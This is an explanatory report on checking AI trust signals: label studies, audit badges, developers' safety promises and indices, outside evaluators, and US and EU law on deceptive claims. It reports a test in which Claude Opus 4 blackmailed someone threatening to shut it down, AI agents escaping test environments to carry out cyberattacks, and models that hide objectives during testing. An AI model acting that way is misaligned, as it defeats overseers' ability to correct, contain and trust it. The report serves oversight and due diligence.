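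The third experiment also found that people trusted an unlabelled system less if they had just seen a labelled one. They rated its competence at 3.92, compared with 4.21 for people who had seen no label. In Pfeuffer's study of smart fridges and voice assistants, however, a missing label did not make people wary. The results may differ because de Almeida and colleagues explicitly stated that the system "has not received a certification label", which real websites seldom do.

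Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, also found that labels raised trust and willingness to use AI, but unlike de Almeida and colleagues, they found stronger effects when more was at stake. Their interviewees thought labels could ease worries about privacy but were less hopeful about worries over model performance, which is sensible because most badges don't cover performance.

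Other studies found little or no effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally didn't change people's trust in an AI system, although it did rise among those who trusted the institution issuing the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had formally verified the system, but understood those seals least.

Tausch and colleagues tested that kind of verification on 520 people in Germany. Participants imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much of it an online bank's adviser should invest. Some got an AI adviser with no assurance, some got one with a certificate from TÜV, a well-known German testing organisation, and some got one with a mathematical proof that it followed clients' preferences. A fourth group got a certified human adviser.

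| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Trust in the three AI advisers hardly differed. The differences in investment among them could easily have been due to chance, so the study is no evidence that a proof makes people invest more, although the paper emphasizes the higher median for the verified adviser. Participants also weren't risking real money. The certificate and the proof made people feel that they understood the adviser better, but the study didn't test whether they did.

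News of one good or bad result affected participants' ratings far more than a formal proof did. Those who then learned that the adviser had made money rated its dependability at 4.91 out of 7, compared with 3.42 for those who learned that it had lost money. The text they read listed market conditions as one cause of the result, so the outcome was partly luck.

In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and asked them about software that helps drivers plan, park and steer. The choice of word made no significant difference to how much people blamed the software for a bad outcome or how confident they felt using it. "Trustworthy" raised only the ratings for ease of use and benevolence. The study made 13 comparisons, and if the word had no effect, chance would still produce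 two or more significant results about 14 per cent of the time, assuming the comparisons were independent. The study had no group without a label, so it can't show whether having a label matters.

The wording around a label may explain much of the disagreement. In their third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues told people that a panel of experts had verified the system against criteria from a European Commission expert group. Tausch and colleagues used a text for the TÜV certificate which stated that it did not ensure the adviser worked correctly. A label probably raises trust when people believe in the issuer and nobody tells them the label's limits, though no experiment has compared the two wordings. In interviews with 16 practitioners, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025, *Bridging the Communication Gap*) also found that the labelling authority's credibility mattered. One practitioner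 compared an AI label to those on washing machines and called it very consumer-friendly, "if what it says is true".

Most of these systems were imaginary and had no real quality, so the experiments can't show whether labels help people choose better ones. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises a study that came closer to testing this, in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before they used the system, certification raised their trust and made them less vigilant, but the effect faded once they had seen how reliable the system was in use. Buyers usually see the badge before using a system, when it has the most influence.

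### Checking a badge

The hospital that is considering WardBrief can check the vendor's badges in an hour or two each.

1. Get the document. For SOC 2 that is the full report, which vendors normally share under a confidentiality agreement. For the ISO standards it is the certificate and the "statement of applicability", a list of the controls the company has adopted or left out. For CE marking it is the EU declaration of conformity. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, note that companies commonly justify limits on outside access by citing trade secrets, privacy and security. Those may be good reasons to black out a network diagram, but not to withhold the auditor's name or opinion.
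2. Look up the issuer. An accounting firm should hold a current licence, which the state's board of accountancy can confirm. The hospital should ask the firm or certification body directly whether it issued this document, using contact details from a public register. A four-digit number next to a CE mark identifies the notified body, and the EU publishes a list of them. With no number, the manufacturer probably assessed the product itself.
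3. Check the accreditation. National bodies such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States assess certifiers and list the standards each may certify. A certifier with accreditation for ISO 27001 may have none for ISO/IEC 42001.
4. Read the scope. It should name the product the hospital is buying and the company that will sign the contract. Many SOC 2 reports leave out suppliers, and if WardBrief sends patients' notes to another company's model, that company's safeguards may be outside the report altogether.
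5. Compare the dates. A SOC 2 report for January to June covers nothing that happened in November. The hospital should ask what has changed since, particularly if the vendor has switched to a new model provider.
6. Read the opinion and the exceptions, which are the tests that a control failed. An "unqualified" opinion is the good kind. A few minor exceptions with sensible responses are normal, and can be a better sign than a spotless report because they suggest that somebody looked.
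7. Ask who paid. The vendor nearly always pays for its own audit, so the fee alone isn't suspicious. It matters more whether the company that prepared the evidence also chose the auditor, and whether the auditor sells the vendor anything else.

If a document is missing or forged, the hospital can quickly reject the vendor's claim. EU law also bans companies from displaying a trust mark without the required authorisation. More often the document is real, and the hospital has to judge how much checking went into it. Auditors test samples, so even an honest report can miss a fault. If a vendor leaves 5 per cent of its former employees' accounts open, an auditor who checks 25 of those accounts has a 28 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong.

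The hospital can also check that the report is specific to this vendor. A real report should include details such as the names of the vendor's systems, the number of accounts the auditor sampled and the dates of particular events. If the hospital has another vendor's report from the same auditor, it can compare the test results sections. The samples and results should differ, even though the standard paragraphs will match.

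Finally, the hospital can pick one control from the report and ask the vendor in writing for the evidence. If the report lists a practice restore from backups every six months, the vendor should have a record of the last one, showing the date, who ran it and how long it took.

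## Checking developers' safety promises against their conduct

An auditor has at least looked at the procedures a certificate covers, but the large developers whose models run inside products like WardBrief, the invented note summariser, also publish promises that no certificate covers. They describe in safety policies what they will do as their models become more dangerous, report in system cards the tests they ran, and commit in public pledges to conduct that customers seldom see. All of these are claims about integrity, and a developer that breaks one gives buyers a reason to doubt the others, including its promises about their data.

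### Turning a promise into something that can fail

Some promises are too vague to break. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that the company had tried to put "caution over speed and prudence over profit". No evidence could show that it hadn't tried. Two months later he made a promise that evidence could show was broken. He said that for the first 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic wouldn't use it for research on making future models more capable. That promise is a good example for the steps.

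1. Find the exact wording. A headline might call this a slowdown. The promise itself covers only some models and one kind of use, and Anthropic describes it as an experiment.
2. Save the version. A dated copy in a public archive is harder to dispute than a screenshot.
3. List what would count as keeping it, before looking for evidence. Somebody has to decide when training ends, which models advance the frontier, and whether a researcher who asks the new model to fix some code has used it for research. If the company hasn't settled these points, the buyer can ask.
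4. Look for evidence from outside the company. Customers can't see how Anthropic's staff use a model, but outside evaluators inside the company might. For other promises the evidence may be a court filing, a regulator's report or a release date that comes before the promised test.
5. Track changes. Comparing the policy with the saved copy every few months shows which sentences have gone. It also matters whether the company announced the change and gave reasons.

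Former employees know things that outsiders don't, but their criticism is often too general to settle whether a company kept a particular promise. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said that the two companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. A buyer can take that as a reason to investigate further, but an account of a specific test that managers skipped would be much stronger evidence.

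A company can also keep a promise that achieves little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the 14-day wait to slowing to 85. If Anthropic trained four such models a year, the waits would total 56 days, about 15 per cent of the year, and its researchers could use the previous model in the meantime. Keeping the promise would therefore be decent evidence of integrity but weak evidence that the risk had fallen.

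System cards need checking too. If a card reports that the developer tested whether a model would help with cyberattacks, the buyer can check whether the developer tested the released version or an earlier one, and whether the card omits any test that appeared in the previous model's card. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public documents rarely give the precise conditions of a test or reveal whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

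### The 2023 White House commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting models' limits. Apple signed in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators in the White House's own words. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024.

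The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored 83.3 per cent, Anthropic 80.0, Google 76.7 and Microsoft 73.3. Apple, which had had only about five months, came last with 13.3.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The average score is 17 per cent in the paper's abstract and 22.9 per cent in its results section, but only the lower figure fits the other numbers. With three indicators, the 16 companies could have scored 48 points in total. Eleven scored nothing, three scored two points each, and the other two must have scored one each, which makes 8 points, or 17 per cent.

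A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment. It doesn't prove that the company broke its word. The company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft, and only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting.

The points are no more conclusive, because a company can earn one by describing a practice it follows badly. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct undermined those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they don't make any.

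The scores are also less precise than they look. The two researchers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76 per cent) before they discussed the rest with their colleagues. Since about half the answers were yes, they would have agreed about half the time by chance, so Cohen's kappa is roughly 0.5. OpenAI and Anthropic differ by one indicator out of 30, which means very little. A buyer will probably learn more from the researchers' reasons and sources, which they published for all 480 scores.

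### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of what companies do. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026, using public documents and a company survey. The index's 37 indicators fall into six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

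Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with 2.66 points, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). On the Index's American grading scale, those scores are a C+ and two Cs. Anthropic was 0.04 short of a B−, and OpenAI was 0.02 short of a C+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The Future of Life Institute reports that the best grade for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling extremely powerful AI, was a D+.

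The experts chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much they disagreed. The experts also have their own views. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded the advocacy group Encode, whose strategy chief has publicly criticised Anthropic, though if anything that makes Anthropic's first place more credible. eWeek notes that the scores don't certify that any particular model behaves safely in use.

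The most useful finding for a buyer may be that developers have changed their promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger line, and some now make pausing depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggests that the system of voluntary pledges has begun to erode before governments have built a replacement.

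### Better scores without safer work

Many system cards show that a new model did better on safety tests than the old one. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues argued in the paper *Safetywashing* that such gains are often weak evidence of safety work. They combined dozens of models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one measure of general capability, then checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark followed it. Many followed it closely, including scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Others, such as scores on some tests of bias, hardly did. A developer could therefore report progress on safety just by training a bigger model.

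A buyer can use a few published scores to check whether greater capability could explain a model's safety gains. Suppose that among earlier models, those that scored 10 points higher on general capability tests also scored about 8 points higher on a truthfulness test. A new model gains 15 points on the capability tests and 12 on truthfulness. Since 0.8 × 15 = 12, greater capability could explain the whole improvement. If the model had gained 20 points on truthfulness, about 8 would need another explanation, such as safety work or leaked test questions.

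The new model still repeats fewer falsehoods, which benefits its users whatever the reason. The argument is only against treating the score as evidence that the developer worked on safety, or that risks which grow with capability are under control. In the 2024 study, more capable models did worse on tests of dangerous knowledge because they knew more that could help someone build a weapon. The models in the study are old, so the relationships it found may have changed.

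### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They wrote that the company warns self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They also accused it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that suited it.

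*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement, but the center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says only that the center joined the signatories. The first signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the founder of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. People with such different aims are unlikely to be protecting one shared interest, but some work for competitors or run AI companies themselves. The number of famous signatories isn't evidence for any particular charge.

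The best-documented charge concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which says what safeguards its models need as they become more capable. In February 2026 the company removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. The claim that it did so "quietly" is harder to defend, since the press and the center's own newsletter covered the change at the time. The Index found the same retreat at three other companies. The signatories respond that only Anthropic markets itself as the safe one.

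Anthropic defends the change by arguing that a developer that paused alone would fall behind the others and do little to reduce the overall risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, which reports this argument, replies that each loosened promise speeds up the race and so encourages further loosening. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. The company alone would judge whether that condition had been met, so outsiders can't hold it to the promise.

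He also defends the wider strategy, which he calls a race to the top. Under this strategy, Anthropic stays among the leaders and shows that careful development is possible, and its rivals copy its practices to keep their recruits and customers. He admits that leading the field also speeds it up, and that Anthropic has made many mistakes.

In October, replying to the same critic at Encode, Amodei had listed nine decisions that he said cost Anthropic money for the sake of safety. One, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), was to hold back the Mythos models, which are very good at hacking, from February until June. During that time, only a few cyber defence partners could use them. Amodei wrote that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Outsiders can check the release dates, but not the lost revenue or what the company would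 have done anyway. He also conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of the criticism better.

Other critics think the argument about pausing focuses on the wrong issue. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, says that Anthropic's policy has always focused on possible future catastrophes and neglected present harms such as ordinary chatbot errors. Her complaint matters more to a hospital buying WardBrief than most of the others do.

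The February change seems to count against the company, though less than the statement implies. Changing a policy in public is more honest than breaking it. But a promise to pause unilaterally is valuable only if it holds when rivals don't pause, and Anthropic gave it up because rivals weren't pausing. Buyers should expect its other unilateral promises, including the 14-day wait, to come under the same pressure, and should get anything they depend on into a contract.

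"Not a safe AI company" can also mean either that a company is less safe than its rivals or that it is unsafe in absolute terms. Max Tegmark signed the statement, and the institute he founded ranks Anthropic first of nine companies on safety. Both judgements can be right if the whole field is unsafe. Someone choosing between Claude and a rival needs the comparison, but a regulator deciding whether anyone should train the next model needs the absolute judgement.

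### When a company publishes its own failures

In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic published cases of their own models misbehaving. These disclosures look like a signal that is hard to fake, because a company with something to hide would rather say nothing.

Anthropic disclosed that during a test Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone who threatened to shut it down, and announced that Mythos Preview could beat nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Vermes (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, calls this "reputational alchemy", arguing that frightening stories make the product look powerful and help the company sell its own solutions. In May 2026 Anthropic attributed the blackmail to internet stories about evil AI, which Vermes took as shifting the blame, but the company also acknowledged that its own later training hadn't improved the behaviour.

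A company can be sincere and still gain from the publicity, so a buyer should consider how much each disclosure could hurt the company. Suppose 60 per cent of careful companies and 50 per cent of careless ones would publish a frightening story that makes their model look brilliant. The story multiplies the odds that the company is careful by 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2. If 40 per cent of careful companies and 5 per cent of careless ones would publish a full log of dull, embarrassing failures, the log multiplies the odds by 8. From even odds, the story raises the chance that the company is careful to 55 per cent, and the log raises it to 89 per cent. The percentages are invented, but they show why a buyer should consider what kind of incident a company discloses.

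Several other facts help to separate the two explanations:

- Who found out first. Publishing a failure that a journalist or a victim was about to reveal costs very little.
- Whether the company has a rule for what it publishes, such as every case in which a model got round a security control. Without a rule it can pick the cases that suit it.
- Whether outsiders could investigate. In July 2026 the evaluator METR published a guide to the questions that an outside investigation of such incidents should answer, and the access it might need.
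- Whether the company then did something expensive, such as delaying a release.

Outsiders can estimate how complete a company's list of incidents is. Suppose it has published 40 incidents, and journalists and researchers have independently found 10, of which 8 are on the list. The list seems to hold about 80 per cent of incidents, which suggests a total of 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50. The true total is probably higher, because outsiders tend to find the incidents that a company can't easily leave out.

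Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR disclosed both incidents even though it believed that nobody had reached sensitive information. The disclosure wouldn't help sell anything, so it is better evidence of honesty than a story about a dangerously clever model, which can serve as advertising.

### How much an outside auditor can see

Brundage and colleagues argue that published documents aren't enough to settle these questions, because some of the evidence has to stay secret and takes an expert to interpret. They propose audits of whole companies, with four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

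| Level | What the auditor works from | What it can support | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information that the company supplies | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | Yes, as the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's statements | Conclusions about risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
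| AAL-3 | Wider access, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Greater confidence about systems, processes and risks | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough access to detect serious deception by the company | Ruling out that the company deceived the auditor in a way that matters | No |

The access they want includes a model's internals, training records, the allocation of computing power, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff, with more at higher levels. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they want to stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. Audit findings should lapse when the facts behind them change, which for AI can happen within days. Some contributors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, so they have an interest in calling for them, but the gap they describe is real.

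In October 2026 Anthropic went further than developers usually do. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit, had begun to get employee-like access and would publish its findings. It also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and said that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. Buyers might ask what other business Accenture does with Anthropic.

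Six METR staff moved into Anthropic, which can't veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But Anthropic can make them remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Someone who had read only that Anthropic had no veto would have expected a fuller report than the one that followed.

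METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up AI research at the company. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but have to trust METR's judgement about what it shows.

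METR's record gives some support for that trust, because its reviews don't always favour the company. METR (2026) thought that Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 generally represented its evidence clearly. Two months later, METR (2026) found that part of another Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, questions and framing. However, METR needs the company's consent for its access and might lose that access.

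Outside auditors may become more common at other developers. The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, promised to bring in independent outside auditors or evaluators.

That would be an improvement on 2023, when the White House created no way to monitor the commitments. But the quality of the audits could vary widely, because "auditors or evaluators" could mean six people working inside the company for months or an accounting firm that reads some policies. For each company, a buyer should ask who chose the auditor, what it may see, whether it may publish a bad result and what the company can remove.

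### What tests of behaviour can't settle

Even a well-placed evaluator may be testing the wrong thing. Seth and Sankarapu argue that no test of outputs can rule out a hidden objective, and they point out that governments now ask for that kind of evidence. A model that hides its objective whenever it is tested leaves the same record as a model that never had one. They call an assurance fragile, even if it is true, when an independent party can't repeat the check or when the claim is stronger than the evidence supports.

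Their argument holds for a model that always recognises a test and never slips. Its importance for a real model depends on how often that model would slip. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that such a model would reveal it in one test out of 1,000. The chance that it gets through 3,000 tests undetected is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so a clean record would cut the probability of a hidden objective from 10 per cent to about half a per cent. If such a model never slips, a clean record leaves the probability at 10 per cent. The tests can't show which case applies. So they can't verify that a model has no hidden objective, but that doesn't make them useless.

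Seth and Sankarapu say that tests of behaviour are usually enough to support narrower claims, such as that a model has some ability, or that its error rates for two groups of people differ by less than a stated amount. Nearly everything a hospital needs to know about WardBrief is of this kind.

For hidden objectives, they want evidence from inside the model. One method is a probe, a simple program trained to recognise a pattern in the model's internal calculations. In one study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. If deceptive answers are very rare, though, most of the probe's flags would be wrong, for the same reason that AI detectors wrongly flag many honest students' work. The probe would still be useful for choosing which answers to investigate, but one flag wouldn't prove deception. A probe trained on one kind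 of deception may also miss other kinds.

The paper acknowledges that methods of this kind are too immature to close the gap alone, and it proposes voluntary trials in which a verifier publishes the result whether or not it can reproduce the developer's evidence. It checks only four of the 21 laws and policies in its inventory against the original legal texts, so its count of the gaps should be treated with caution. Its estimate of what outside evaluators can see is based on arrangements from 2024 and 2025, before METR's staff moved into Anthropic. Closer access could narrow the gap if it includes the model's internal calculations, but it wouldn't meet the paper's first condition while other researchers can't access the evidence.

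A buyer can refuse an absolute claim and ask for a bounded one. For example, "Our model has no hidden goals" could become "In October, outside evaluators ran 3,000 tests designed to tempt this version into deception and found two cases, which we describe here". If the vendor puts that in writing, the buyer can ask the evaluators whether it is true.

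## Acting on a false signal

When a vendor's written claim fails a check, the buyer can respond in several ways, from writing to the vendor to complaining to a regulator. The buyer should usually start by writing to the vendor, because the check itself may be wrong. If the fault could hurt someone, though, the buyer should stop relying on the tool first. For example, a hospital shouldn't wait for a reply if it finds that WardBrief, the invented note summariser, leaves out patients' allergies.

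### Asking for the evidence

The letter should quote the claim with its date, describe the check and its result, and ask for the evidence the vendor held when it made the claim. An American vendor should already have that evidence and be able to send it at once. A test the vendor ran after making the claim may show that the claim is true, but not that the vendor had grounds for making it.

The vendor may have a good explanation, perhaps that the hospital tested an old version, or that it counted missing facts as errors while the vendor counted only wrong ones. In the second case both figures can be right, but the brochure's claim means less than it appeared to, and the vendor should reword it.

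### Writing the claim into the contract

Many contracts contain an "entire agreement" clause, under which the contract replaces everything the parties said earlier. The brochure's 98 per cent figure may then have no contractual force, so the buyer should write the claim into the contract, with a test for it and a remedy if the product fails.

For WardBrief, the clause could let the hospital pick 300 summaries at random each quarter and have two doctors compare them with the full notes. If 12 or more summaries contained a wrong or missing fact, the vendor would have 30 days to fix the tool and pass a new test. If the tool failed again, the hospital could end the contract and recover its prepaid fees.

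The limit of 12 faulty summaries allows for chance. A tool that gets 98 per cent of summaries right produces 6 faulty ones in 300 on average, and reaches 12 in about one test in 50. A tool that gets 95 per cent right would fail about four tests in five.

A remedy the hospital can apply itself, such as withholding part of the fee, is more useful than one that requires a lawsuit. If the vendor advertises 98 per cent but will guarantee only 90, its lawyers may just be cautious, but the hospital should plan for something closer to 90.

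### Publishing the finding

Publishing a failed check warns other buyers and sometimes leads the vendor to change its claim. Evolv, the weapons scanner company, reworded its claim about British government testing after the BBC looked into it.

Before publishing test results, the buyer should check its contract, because some software licences forbid this. It should report any security flaw to the vendor privately and allow time to fix it. A useful report gives the product version, the date, how the buyer chose and scored the cases, and the vendor's reply. It should describe what the buyer measured and not accuse the vendor of lying. "Nine of 30 summaries left out a diagnosis" is much easier to defend in court than "the vendor lied", which requires proof of what the vendor knew.

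### Complaining to a regulator

The right regulator depends on the signal and on where the buyer is.

| False signal | Rule | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| An accuracy figure without evidence | Section 5 of the FTC Act, and similar state laws | The FTC; state attorneys general |
| A chatbot that implies it is a licensed nurse | California's AB 489 | The state's licensing boards for health professions |
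| A developer's false statement about catastrophic risk | California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general |
| A seal that nobody awarded, shown to consumers | The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | National consumer authorities and courts |
| A chatbot that manipulates people into serious harm | The EU's AI Act | National authorities for the Act |

A complaint should include the saved claim, the test results and the correspondence with the vendor. The FTC takes reports at ReportFraud.ftc.gov, but it doesn't settle individual disputes. It usually keeps its requests for a company's evidence private, so the person who complained may hear nothing for a long time.

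### What counts as deception in the United States

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) explained that it considers a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that the claim fooled anyone. A vendor that miscopied a test score in good faith can therefore break the law.

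A reading counts as reasonable if a significant minority of reasonable consumers share it, even if most people don't. This helps with signals that make no explicit claim, such as a green tick beside an answer. If a buyer asks 50 users what the tick means and 15 think a person checked the answer, that survey is the kind of evidence the FTC considers. When a company aims a product at a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand the signal.

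Small print may not make up for a misleading headline, because many people read only the headline. A line under the chat window saying that AI can make mistakes probably wouldn't excuse a false claim of 99 per cent accuracy.

The FTC also requires vendors to have evidence for their objective claims. Under its advertising policy, a seller who makes such a claim implies that they have a reasonable basis for it, so making the claim without one is deceptive. A vendor that advertises "tests prove" must have those tests. If an ad doesn't say what evidence supports it, the amount required depends on the product, the harm a false claim could do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of testing and what experts consider reasonable. A tool that summarises hospital notes should therefore need much stronger evidence than one that recommends music. Approval from an industry body doesn't automatically protect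 a company.

The rule covers objective claims but not mere praise, which lawyers call puffery. "The assistant you'll love" is puffery, since nobody would expect documents to support it, while "98% accurate" is an objective claim. Context can change how a phrase is classified. A company that called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" said this was puffery, but the FTC disagreed because the phrase made the company's other exaggerated claims more believable. "Safe" and "trustworthy" are harder to classify. On a poster they may be praise, but beside a list of tests they could easily imply that the product passed those tests.

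A first violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act usually leads to an order about future conduct rather than a fine, as with Workado, the AI detector company. A settlement can still help customers. In November 2024 the FTC accused Evolv of making false claims about what its scanners could detect, and the settlement let certain schools cancel their contracts. Individuals can't sue under Section 5, but many state consumer laws allow private suits.

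### California's newer rules

Since January 2026, SB 53 has banned frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It defines frontier developers as companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The law also bans developers with annual revenue above $500 million from misleading people about whether they follow their own published safety framework.

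SB 53 makes an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so sincerity alone doesn't excuse a careless statement. Sellers don't have this defence under Section 5.

Only the large developers face penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum is 0.2 per cent of that revenue, and for the biggest developers it is far less. A public finding that a developer lied about its safety work would probably cost it more in lost customers and staff.

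Under SB 53, large developers can also face penalties for failing to follow their own frameworks, so a promise becomes enforceable once it is in one. They may still change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, so a company can openly drop a promise, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

AB 489, also in force since January 2026, bans terms in an AI product's advertising or behaviour that imply a licensed human health professional is providing the advice. Each use is a separate violation. A therapy chatbot that gives users a licence number clearly violates the law. "Founded by doctors" probably doesn't, because it describes the company's history rather than who wrote the advice. The law covers only health care, so a complaint about a chatbot that poses as a tax adviser has to use the general rules.

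### What EU law bans

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, including displaying a trust mark or quality mark without the necessary authorisation and falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved a product. An authority doesn't have to show that a listed practice influenced anyone. For claims that aren't on the list, such as an inflated accuracy figure, it has to show that the claim was likely to affect an average consumer's decision.

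The Directive also covers companies that break a code of conduct they say they follow, if the commitment was firm and outsiders could verify it. "We delete conversations after 30 days" would meet that test, unlike a general claim such as "we put people first." The Directive protects only consumers, so a hospital buying WardBrief has to rely on its contract and on separate rules about misleading advertising to businesses.

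Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems from using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour by seriously weakening their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the resulting decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, which excludes most false trust signals. A companion app that makes a user feel guilty for leaving is manipulative, but getting them to send a few extra messages isn't significant harm. A chatbot that persuaded people to stop taking their medication would be a much stronger case. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

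The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the act would replace the Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, keeping its substance and adding nearly twenty specific obligations. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, has taken a position yet, so the Directive still applies.

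The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would include bans on manipulative design and cover AI agents that act for consumers, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but thinks it still leaves users with too much of the work of protecting themselves. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), Sibony, Esposito and colleagues also see real advances but question the proposal's scope and coherence. By contrast, the technology industry group CCIA argues in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026) that much of the proposal duplicates current law.

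### Two open disputes

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). It had opened the investigation that summer. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported cases in which their AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

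Two weeks later the agency demanded documents from both. According to a source quoted in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), the demands ran to more than 50 pages each and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The marketing materials would let investigators compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, and that a spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models.

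These demands are a way to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit, so a buyer shouldn't treat them as a finding that either company broke the law.

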